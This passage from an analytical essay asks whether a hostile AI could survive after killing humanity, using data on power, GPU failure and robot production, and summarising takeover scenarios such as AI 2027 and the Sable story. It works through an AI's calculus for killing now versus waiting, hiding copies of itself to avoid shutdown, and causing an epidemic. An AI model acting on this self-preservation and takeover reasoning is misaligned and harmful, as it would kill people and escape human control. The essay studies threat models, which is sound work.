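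An AI would have to disconnect electricity customers deliberately, because their fridges and air conditioners would keep running after they died, as xkcd cartoonist Randall Munroe points out in a video described in Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out*. Grid operators already know how to cut people off. Crump (2022) recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that power plants could not meet demand during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, so customers had to go without power.

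Software cannot drive an old bulldozer or replace a burst pipe, though. Some coal plants have controls that have hardly changed since the 1950s, and an AI might be unable to operate them remotely. Its best chance would probably be a data center near a large dam, because a dam needs no fuel deliveries. Another possibility is a microgrid, a small local power network that can run separately from the main grid. National Geographic reports that a well-designed microgrid with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls could supply power with little human involvement. Without people to make repairs, either arrangement would fail once something important broke.

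A small grid might also have trouble handling sudden changes in a data center's power use. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technology company Meta described training a large AI model on about 16,000 GPUs. When all of them paused or restarted together, the site's power use could jump or fall instantly by tens of megawatts, which strained even the ordinary grid. An AI running on one dam would have to smooth out its demand or risk shutting down its only power supply.

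Cooling would be the next weak point, because servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Even with people maintaining the equipment, midday heat made the speed of Meta's GPUs vary by 1 or 2 percent over the day. Cooling rarely causes trouble when staff are there to service the pumps and fans. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a later training job at Meta, and only two came from the cooling system. But if a pump seized up with nobody to fix it, the servers it cooled would have to shut down, even if their chips still worked.

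The computers themselves need little human attention from hour to hour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, yet people had to intervene significantly only three times. Software handled the others, mostly by finding the faulty machine and restarting the job. Software can take a broken server out of use, but a person still has to replace the failed part, or the data center will slowly run out of working machines.

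Smaller data centers show what neglect can do. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors on Delta, an American research computer with 1,168 GPUs. Many of the errors required an engineer to reset a GPU, reboot a server or replace hardware. One recovery took 23 hours, and another fault lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. These cases partly overstate an AI's dependence on people, since it could watch for errors and send reboot commands as well as an engineer, and probably better, but it would still need people or robots to replace hardware.

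### How long the chips would last

Suppose a fraction *f* of an AI's chips fails permanently each year and nobody replaces them. After *t* years, the share still working is

(1 − *f*)^*t*.

Meta's training run gives a rough value for *f*. During those 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, the figure TrendForce also reports. (TrendForce multiplies this by three to say that about 27 percent would fail in three years, but the total is closer to 25 percent if only chips that are still working can fail.) At 9 percent a year, 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years, and 39 percent after ten.

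The true rate of permanent failures could be much lower, since a chip that interrupts a job may still work. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies in which engineers could resolve 22.7 percent and 73 percent of failures by restarting on the same hardware. If those shares applied to Meta's GPU failures, *f* would fall from 9 percent to about 7 percent using the first study's figure, or 2.4 percent using the second's.

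Meta's later training job, on about 32,000 GPUs, also had fewer GPU faults. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the GPUs' processors and main memory caused about 30 percent of them. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 3 such faults a year for every 100 GPUs.

According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported higher hardware failure rates, of 2 to 5 percent a month, in its AI data centers, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. These rates include failures of parts other than chips, but a server with a dead power supply is also useless if nobody can fix it. The table uses IBM's lower figure, 2 percent a month, as a pessimistic case.

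| Failure rate | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (Meta's later job) | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% a year (Meta's Llama 3 run) | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 30% | 9% | 3 years |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate would probably change. The longest good record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4,220 of Titan's 19,319 older GPUs failed, or 22 percent. That averages about 3.5 percent a year if all served for seven years, and somewhat more if some served for less. But many of the failures came around three and a half years in, so a forecast based on Titan's first year or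 two could have been badly wrong.

Titan's failures also depended on cooling. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that more than 95 percent of the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in, survived for three years. After six years, over 90 percent of those in the coolest positions within this group were still working, compared with somewhat over 60 percent in the warmest. A data center with failing fans and clogged filters would presumably lose chips faster than Titan did.

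Claims that AI chips last only about three years are mostly about how long the chips stay profitable. Fortune (2026) reports one investor's argument that companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, although the chips stop earning enough to justify that cost after about three. An AI with no customers and no competitors would not need its chips to be profitable. Goedecke notes that Google says it still uses eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. Goedecke also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that went on sale in 2020.

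An AI that only wanted to keep running could also manage with older or fewer chips. Training a large new model usually requires many thousands of GPUs working at once, but running a finished model does not. Financial analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say a larger number of old chips can often do the job of the newest ones.

An AI could make its supply of chips last even longer by switching most of them off. Say it controls 100,000 GPUs and can survive on 10,000. If it runs all of them and loses 9 percent a year, it will drop below 10,000 after about 24 years. If it runs only 10,000 and turns on a spare whenever one fails, it will lose 900 a year, and its 90,000 spares will in theory last a century. In reality, the spares would corrode or fail in storage, and the wiring and cooling around them would decay. But AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years is a poor guide to when an AI would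 run out of chips, because at a 9 percent failure rate, more than half would still work after seven years even if it ran them all constantly.

### Run-down time against rebuilding time

The main objection to the suicide argument is that an AI would not need to be able to do every human job on the day it killed everyone. For instance, it would not need to know how to make chips yet, as long as it expected to learn before its existing ones wore out. Even refueling power plants could wait for some time if the AI cut off every other user of electricity. It could also use the fuel, metal and spare parts that people left behind.

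This turns the question into a race. For each thing *i* that the AI cannot do without, let *T_i* be its run-down time, and let *R_i* be how long the AI would take to replace or repair it without people. The AI survives only if

*R_i* < *T_i* for every *i*.

The AI has to win every one of these races, because a data center full of good chips is useless without power, much as the silver ore at Zacatecas was of little use without mercury.

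The objection is convincing about chips. Given ten or twenty years, an AI would have a reasonable chance of recovering the lost skills, especially if it could study the factories, the machines and any records the engineers left. It would not have to match today's best chips or sell them at a profit. To keep 10,000 GPUs running at a 9 percent annual failure rate, it would have to make only 900 a year, though a factory that makes 900 advanced chips probably needs most of the same machines and materials as one that makes millions. The AI might prefer to design a cruder chip that is easier to make.

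The argument is much less convincing for power and maintenance, where *T_i* may be only hours or days. An AI that controlled the software could extend this to weeks, or perhaps to a year or more at a nuclear plant or a dam, if nothing important broke. But equipment does break, and the AI could not spend ten years learning to fix a pump that its servers needed within hours. It would need machines that could do such repairs from the first day at the sites it meant to keep.

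The AI could therefore survive with far less than a fully automated economy, but it would need some robots. A few well-chosen sites, with spare parts and enough capable robots to maintain them, might give it the years it needed to rebuild everything else. Some of these could be other people's robots. RAND has warned in a separate paper that there may one day be millions of robots that a hostile AI could take over with a software update. Many of these might be unable to repair a transformer, and they would need maintenance too.

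So killing everyone today would very probably destroy the AI responsible, mainly because no one would be left to keep the electricity on and make repairs. The need for new chips, which AI Impacts also emphasizes, matters much less to this argument. The argument would begin to fail once robots could keep a handful of power plants and data centers running, well before AI could run the whole supply chain.

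An AI might also gamble before reaching that point. Waiting has its own dangers, because people could shut the AI down or build a rival AI with different goals. Let *p* be the probability that the AI would manage to rebuild in time if it killed everyone now, and let *q* be the probability that something would stop it if it waited until it was self-sufficient. If it cares only about surviving to pursue its goals, it does better to kill now when

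*p* > 1 − *q*.

If an AI has a 50 percent chance of rebuilding after killing everyone and a 30 percent chance of being stopped if it waits, it should wait, because waiting gives it a 70 percent chance of survival. If the chance of being stopped is 60 percent, waiting gives it only a 40 percent chance, so killing everyone now gives it better odds. Killing everyone can therefore be the AI's best option for survival even when doing so is quite likely to destroy it. Under current conditions, with few robots that could do the repairs, the chance of rebuilding, *p*, is presumably close to zero, and the AI would have to be almost certain of being stopped before killing everyone improved its odds.

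An AI could also make waiting safer. It might hide copies of itself in rented data centers and pay for them with money it earned online. This would lower *q*, and the AI would still need people to keep those data centers running. An AI that people had cornered would have a high *q* and much less to lose.

All of this assumes that the AI estimates *p* reasonably well. That is hard given AI Impacts' point about untested skills, since an AI that has never maintained a power grid may not know how badly it would do. A careful AI would treat this uncertainty as a reason to wait, but a careless one might kill everyone without thinking about repairs, and learn of the problem only when a pump failed and it couldn't fix it.

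## When AI could do without human workers

An AI could survive the death of every human once machines did all the work that keeps it running. Ajeya Cotra thinks machines will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, guesses fifty years and thinks it may never happen. He would not be surprised if AI became clever enough within ten years, but he doubts that enough good robots will exist by then.

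### What counts as self-sufficient

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". An AI that kept running in a few data centers on leftover chips and spare parts would not meet this definition until it had rebuilt the industries that made those chips and parts.

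The AI could make its first extra copies without new hardware, for instance by compressing itself into smaller models so that more of them fit on the same chips. Once such savings ran out, its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution, and protect itself from geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids.

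An AI could have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose it knows how to direct a robot to repair a transformer, but power companies have never bought the robots because they already employ repair crews. If the crews died, the AI would have no robots to make the repairs. It might find a clever way around this, as Cotra allows, but it might also lose power before it could build the robots.

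Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on what people have actually built. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can, because automated work would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Much of Lee's disagreement is with this expectation.

Cotra also predicts a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure how much the system depends on them. An AI might be just as unsure, and it could kill the last few thousand workers because it mistakenly believed it no longer needed them.

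### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People would probably become less useful to AI gradually. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages, defined by what would happen to a sector's output if people suddenly could not work in it.

Farming has not reached any of them. If farmers lost their tractors and other machines, their yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. Without farmers, yields would fall by 100 percent, because no one would drive the tractors. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because most of the harvest requires both people and machines.

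Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. They reach parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, although people may still be better at many of the tasks. They reach supremacy when removing people would raise output. Machines have already reached supremacy in chess. A person who plays alongside a chess program can do no better than approve its moves, so anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would leave the person out.

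If *Y* is what people and machines produce together, *M* is what the machines would produce alone, and *H* is what the people would produce alone, the stages are:

- adequacy: *M* > 0
- parity: *M* > *H*
- supremacy: *M* > *Y*

The table gives an example of each. Only the farming row is based on a real estimate.

| Stage | Together (*Y*) | Machines alone (*M*) | People alone (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
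| Before adequacy (farming today) | 100 | 0 | under 10 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Parity | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 8 |

If the sector is AI production, meaning everything from mines to data centers needed to make and run AI, the stages also show how much an AI would lose by killing its workers. Before adequacy, the AI can't survive once its stocks run down. In this example, an AI at adequacy loses 98 percent of its output but survives if the remaining 2 percent is enough to replace what wears out. At parity it loses 60 percent. At supremacy it gains 5 percent, because it no longer has to feed people or work around them.

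There could be a long period in which an AI would survive killing everyone but would lose most of its industry. During that time, an AI trying to grow quickly would have a good reason to keep its human workers alive, unless it gained more from their deaths.

AI research is likely to pass through the stages earlier than AI production, because researchers mostly work on computers. Cotra thinks research adequacy is very close and would not be shocked if it had already arrived. Its arrival would be hard to notice, since no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it. Her best guess is that if AI agents replaced all the human researchers now, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that.

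Few others have published a comparable forecast. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, roughly double its author's earlier figure. The author had been impressed by AI's performance on huge programming jobs that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Much research needs more new ideas or produces results that are harder to check, and the author calls the estimate unstable.

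An AI does not need new research to keep running, so losing every AI researcher would not shut it down. But automating research could eventually help AI do without human workers. Cotra expects AI systems that had reached research supremacy to learn mining, electrical engineering and the control of robots from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee thinks that could take decades.

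### The forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and that it could happen sooner. Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's pessimism comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's robots were delivering lunches along the sidewalks. The robots, simple boxes on wheels, worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspects they needed too much upkeep for the small profit on each delivery.

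He expects the same with humanoid robots, which could in principle take over jobs designed for people. He thinks nobody yet has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, and that once somebody does, it will take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

### Robot hands and breakdowns

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, as was the case with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

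Tesla's experience suggests that both of them are right. In October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, postponed customer deliveries of its humanoid robot, Optimus, until around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk described the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability as unsolved, and agreed that the hand was the main hardware problem. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and unlike skin they cannot heal.

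Better AI is making robots more capable. Figure, an American company, tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent when Figure left a dataset of human behavior out of the training. But robots that fail at household tasks almost half the time are not ready to look after a power station.

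Lee is at least as worried about breakdowns. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. He imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery, and needs repairs after a few days. He says nobody will find a robot worth using if an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory. One of Musk's stated goals for Optimus is for it not to wear out after a month.

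Lee admits that quantity can partly make up for quality. If robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could gradually redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. But an AI that had just killed everyone would have to use the existing knobs.

### Chip factories

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts also emphasizes this kind of tacit knowledge.

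Cotra answered that companies would train AI on these jobs while the experts were still around, because automating the work would be profitable. She also said that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not sure about the profit. He guessed that machines already did most of the routine work in chip factories and that people mainly fixed them. Replacing the workers would save some wages but might not produce many more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new factories in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected.

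Events at Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, support parts of both positions. Lee's guess about routine work looks right. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes Samsung's chip factories as already highly automated and reports that a new robotics team will aim to automate the work that people still do by hand. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team will probably start with routine equipment maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers.

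But Samsung evidently thinks automating the remaining work is worth the money. It wants factories without workers by 2030, and *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) connects the plan to an expensive dispute over bonuses. If that is the motive, the faster production Lee asks about is only part of the possible benefit. A company may also automate so that its workers cannot threaten to stop production. Mine owners in colonial Mexico faced similar pressure from skilled miners and had to offer them a share of the ore.

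A target for 2030 may not be met. In November 2026, Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly still working on a common way to charge the mobile robots in their factories (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned*). If they were still agreeing on chargers, they are probably a long way from having robots that can take apart and rebuild a lithography machine. Data centers also still need people to replace broken parts.

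### The last 1 percent

Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra gave no breakdown, and the number depends heavily on which workers are included. Chip engineers need farmers to feed them, for example, much as the miners on Hispaniola needed Taíno farmers. But even 80 million people would be about 1 percent of the world's population, so most people now alive may contribute little or nothing to AI's survival.

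She would like researchers to map the AI production stack in detail and track how this number changes. She says that if the number fell below a few thousand, an AI might manage with workers it had coerced or persuaded.

Lee does not expect the number to fall that far for a long time. In most factories, the cheapest arrangement is a simple robot that does 90 percent of a task and a person who does the rest, perhaps by carrying over a box of parts so the robot never has to walk. As robots improve, companies will raise the robot's share to 95 or 99 percent and use the savings to produce more. They will have little reason to spend heavily on automating the last 1 percent.

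Suppose 30 million people do the work now and machines take over 99 percent of it. The rest would still take 300,000 people. They could not all live in one place, because some would have to work at particular sites, such as a mine in Chile, and others would have to climb telephone poles or thread cables through crawl spaces. Many would be idle most of the time, so the actual number would probably be higher. If they all died, the AI would still break down, even with 99 percent of the work automated.

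Factories in 2026 look a lot like Lee's description. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in use. More than 600,000 were installed in 2025, over thirty times the number of humanoids shipped that year. BMW has been testing a humanoid in South Carolina that moves parts from containers into trolleys, and one of its managers says such robots are still slower than people. Ben Armstrong, an MIT researcher quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), says a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

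Humanoid robots can be very good at a single task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, and another that cut the time to tap a hole in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. Aitu, a Chinese company, says its robots correctly separate pieces of one kind of fabric, for one kind of garment, 97 percent of the time. Its general manager says the robots still cannot run a whole production process without people.

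A small failure rate matters more when there are many steps. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it will complete the repair without a mistake only 54 percent of the time (0.97^20). In a normal factory, a person fixes the mistakes in the other 46 percent. Lee compares this to Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, whose software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago. Progress from there to 99.99 percent was very hard to predict.

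Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work. She points to mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods. Later, companies trained AI on a broad range of material, and it learned to write essays, program and answer history questions at around the same time. If physical work follows this pattern, nobody will have to automate the work at the telephone pole and the Chilean mine one by one.

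### How fast robots could multiply

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth and falling costs become quite predictable once they get going, but said repairs would remain a problem.

Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years they have made

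10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

robots in total. That is 310,000 after five years and 10.2 million after ten. Two more years would bring the total to about 41 million, which is in the range of Cotra's tens of millions.

This count includes every robot made, even broken ones. If each robot lasts for a fixed time and nobody repairs it, only those made within that time still work. The table assumes that factories make robots at a steady rate within each year.

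| Robot lifetime | Working robots after 10 years | Year in which 10 million are working | New robots needed each year to keep 10 million working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10.2 million | 10th | none |
| 5 years | 9.9 million | 11th | 2 million |
| 1 year | 5.1 million | 11th | 10 million |
| 1 month | 430,000 | 15th | 120 million |
| 1 week | 98,000 | 17th | 520 million |

Short robot lifetimes matter less while output keeps doubling. Robots that last only a year delay the 10 million mark by about a year, and robots that last a month delay it by about four years. Short lifetimes become a bigger problem when growth slows, because keeping 10 million one-month robots working would take 120 factories the size of the one Tesla is building to make a million a year.

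An AI that had killed everyone would face a stricter limit, because its robots would have to build their own replacements. If making one robot takes *m* years of robot labor, including the mining and all the parts, and each robot works for *ℓ* years, then replacing worn-out robots uses up a fraction

*m* / *ℓ*

of all the robots' working time. Suppose *m* is 0.1, or about five weeks. Robots that last ten years spend 1 percent of their time on replacements, and robots that last one year spend 10 percent. Robots that last a month would have to spend 120 percent, which is impossible, so their numbers would shrink to nothing however many there were at the start. Repairing robots instead of scrapping them would help, but only if the repairs took less work than building new ones.

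Actual output has been growing faster than in the example. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, six times as many as the year before, according to CGTN's *China leads the global humanoid robot rise in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 to ship in 2026, according to its *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). If output doubled every year after that, the cumulative total would pass 10 million during 2033.

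Counts of humanoid robots are unreliable. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 worldwide and IDC nearly 25,000, but a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The three organizations may define "humanoid" differently.

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC expects humanoid robot shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If that is an annual figure, shipments would slightly more than double every year from 2025. A shortage of parts could slow this growth. *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (克雷西, 2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, reports that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers (precision gears used in robot joints), about six times what the world now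 makes. Current output would therefore be enough for fewer than 170,000 such robots a year, even if nobody else needed the gears. Investors may also lose patience. In September, Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics had shelved its stock listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of other listings.

Most of the robots are not yet doing much work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 percent of those shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Only 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total.

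Lee said in the debate that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the 2026 figures somewhat support Cotra's view. The average price of a humanoid also fell by about a fifth in a year, to just under $30,000. But Lee was also watching for robots that are easy to repair, and Tesla's troubles suggest that those will take a while longer.

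Robots' lack of skill, rather than their small number, is probably what protects people at the moment. An AI that only wanted to keep a few power plants and data centers going might need a few thousand capable robots. Factories already make more humanoids than that every month, but those humanoids can't do the repairs. If Cotra is right about robots' brains, better software might fix part of that quickly, long before factories had made 10 million robots.

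### Machines unlike today's robots

Everything so far assumes that machines would replace people by doing similar work with metal arms and hands. Lee thinks this may be impossible in some respects. Airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but no engineer knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Human hands repair themselves, and manufacturers may have no way to make steel and plastic hands that do the same.

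Cotra instead concludes from the same difficulty that, if biology is better at this, a very intelligent AI might use something like it. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research until they have designed tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests in her Planned Obsolescence post that AI might eventually run inside machines like bacteria, which double within hours and build themselves out of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI with such machines would not have to wait for humanoid robot factories or a supply of gears.

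Nobody has built anything like this, so the robot statistics are little help in estimating how likely it is. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks this might require a new approach that takes decades to develop. They disagree here about how much a very intelligent mind can speed up laboratory work, where experiments take time and often fail for unforeseen reasons.

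### Whether a superintelligence would have any use for people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people would be almost useless to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. They use the chess example too, and add that doctors working with a diagnostic AI often do worse than the AI alone. They also reject some people's hope that an AI would value human advice because humans think differently, arguing that it could design a range of AI minds far more varied than humans and cheaper to run.

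They believe that people who expect an AI to keep humans around usually start from the outcome they want and then look for a reason. They say it is better to ask what the AI wants and what the most efficient way to get it would be. Keeping humans around might be one way, but they think it is rarely the best.

In Cotra's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares are describing AI supremacy in every kind of work. That is a plausible end point, but chess is a poor guide to how soon AI would reach it. A chess program needs only a computer and electricity to play well without a human partner, while a superintelligence would also need robots to do physical work without people.

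Their claim applies "once you're a superintelligence", but they don't say when that would be. They also leave out the period between an AI becoming that intelligent and having machines to replace the people who maintain it. During that period it could find people slow, expensive and error-prone and still need them to repair the pumps. How long this lasts depends mostly on the question Cotra and Lee disagree about. If a superintelligence could invent and build its own replacement workers in a month, its need for human ones would give it a reason to spare them for only about that long. People would have much more time to notice what it was building if the work took decades.

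## Whether an AI could cause mass deaths while it still needs workers

An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive. But if it needs only tens of millions of workers, as Cotra guesses, that reason doesn't apply to most people. The AI might wait until robots had replaced its workers and then kill everyone. It might instead kill some people sooner and keep the rest working, perhaps by force. It might also ruin its own workforce because it had no better option, made a mistake or acted in a hurry.

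### Waiting for robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next several years, with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using a powerful AI despite signs that the AI is working against the company. The AI wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects.

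By December 2027 the AI's successor could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It prefers to give officials excellent advice and let them hand over power. In 2028 it also needs a huge amount of human labor. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. The AI directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month.

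Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that these zones, if fully automated, would take about a year to double in size. Trade with the ordinary human economy makes them grow faster, so killing people in 2028 would slow the AI down even if it could survive without them.

People become obsolete in 2029, except in a few niche industries. By then a single AI has replaced the American and Chinese systems, under a deal they made to avoid fighting each other. It still waits, because it can improve its odds by gathering more power, and people trust it more with every week that it doesn't betray them. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone so that it can use the land they live on for factories and solar panels.

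In this story, the AI's need for human labor postpones the deaths by a year or two. By the time it kills people, the AI is in much the same position as Winthrop's colonists, who had workers of their own and wanted the land.

The number of robots in *AI 2027* is at least consistent with Cotra's guess. If factories made a million a month at the start of 2029 and their output doubled every year, they would have made about 32 million more by mid-2030. Reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 is harder to believe. Factories around the world installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025, so output would have to rise twentyfold, and the new robots would need to do repairs that today's robots can't. *AI 2027* compares the effort to the Second World War, when governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks, except that superintelligent AI would manage it.

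If Lee is right that self-sufficiency is about fifty years away, waiting would be much riskier for the AI. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that people or a rival AI will stop it. Its chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

An AI that faces a 5 percent risk each year has an 88 percent chance of lasting two and a half years, but only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. If it can reduce the yearly risk to half a percent, its chance of lasting fifty years rises to 78 percent. The AI in *AI 2027* reduces its risk by winning over governments and making peace with its rival. An AI that had already taken power could also wait for robots because its yearly risk would be low, but one that people were still trying to control might not be able to.

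### Killing some people and keeping the rest

An AI could also kill huge numbers of people long before it could do without human workers. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and announce that they are in charge. Between a few percent and half of humanity sides with them. The war that follows kills a large share of the world's population while the AIs still need people to run the economy. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable and entertained until they have quietly built enough robots to replace them, and then kill the survivors too.

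Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more calculated version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes from the company that made it and soon worries mostly about competitors, some of them in military laboratories it cannot reach. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable looks for a way to weaken people's control over AI while preserving the infrastructure it depends on. It rejects killing everyone because no one would maintain the data centers, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten.

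Sable therefore causes an epidemic that people can fight only with its help. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. People devote every GPU in the world to finding treatments, which means running Sable on all of them. With so many jobs unfilled, people also stop resisting automation. Factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead, and build more as more people die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to make itself far more intelligent without changing its goals, and it soon no longer needs people.

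Sable gains computing power, fewer competitors and freedom to automate (*G* in the earlier comparison), but loses a tenth of its workers (*L*). That loss could be fairly small. If 30 million people keep AI running and 3 million of them die, billions of survivors could in principle fill the empty jobs, much as Potosí kept finding miners in a shrinking population. Robots would at present replace those workers much more slowly. At the roughly 50,000 humanoids a year that one firm forecast for 2026, manufacturers would need sixty years to make 3 million.

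It is less clear that the deaths would speed up automation. A shortage of workers normally raises wages, and higher wages make robots a better investment. But the dead also stop buying things, so employers have less work to fill. In a standard textbook model of an economy where owners of machines and buildings receive a third of all income, wages rise by a factor of

*s*^(−1/3)

when a fraction *s* of the workers survives and all the machines do. Wages go up by less than 4 percent if a tenth of the workers die, and by 26 percent if half of them die. They more than double if nine-tenths die. The model treats all workers as interchangeable and ignores the chaos of an epidemic, but it suggests that losing a tenth of the workforce would do little to the price of ordinary labor. Jobs in which an unusual share of the specialists had died would be an exception.

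Colonial employers who lost workers mostly looked for other people rather than machines. This is weak evidence about the future, since they had few machines to choose from and an AI could not import workers from another continent.

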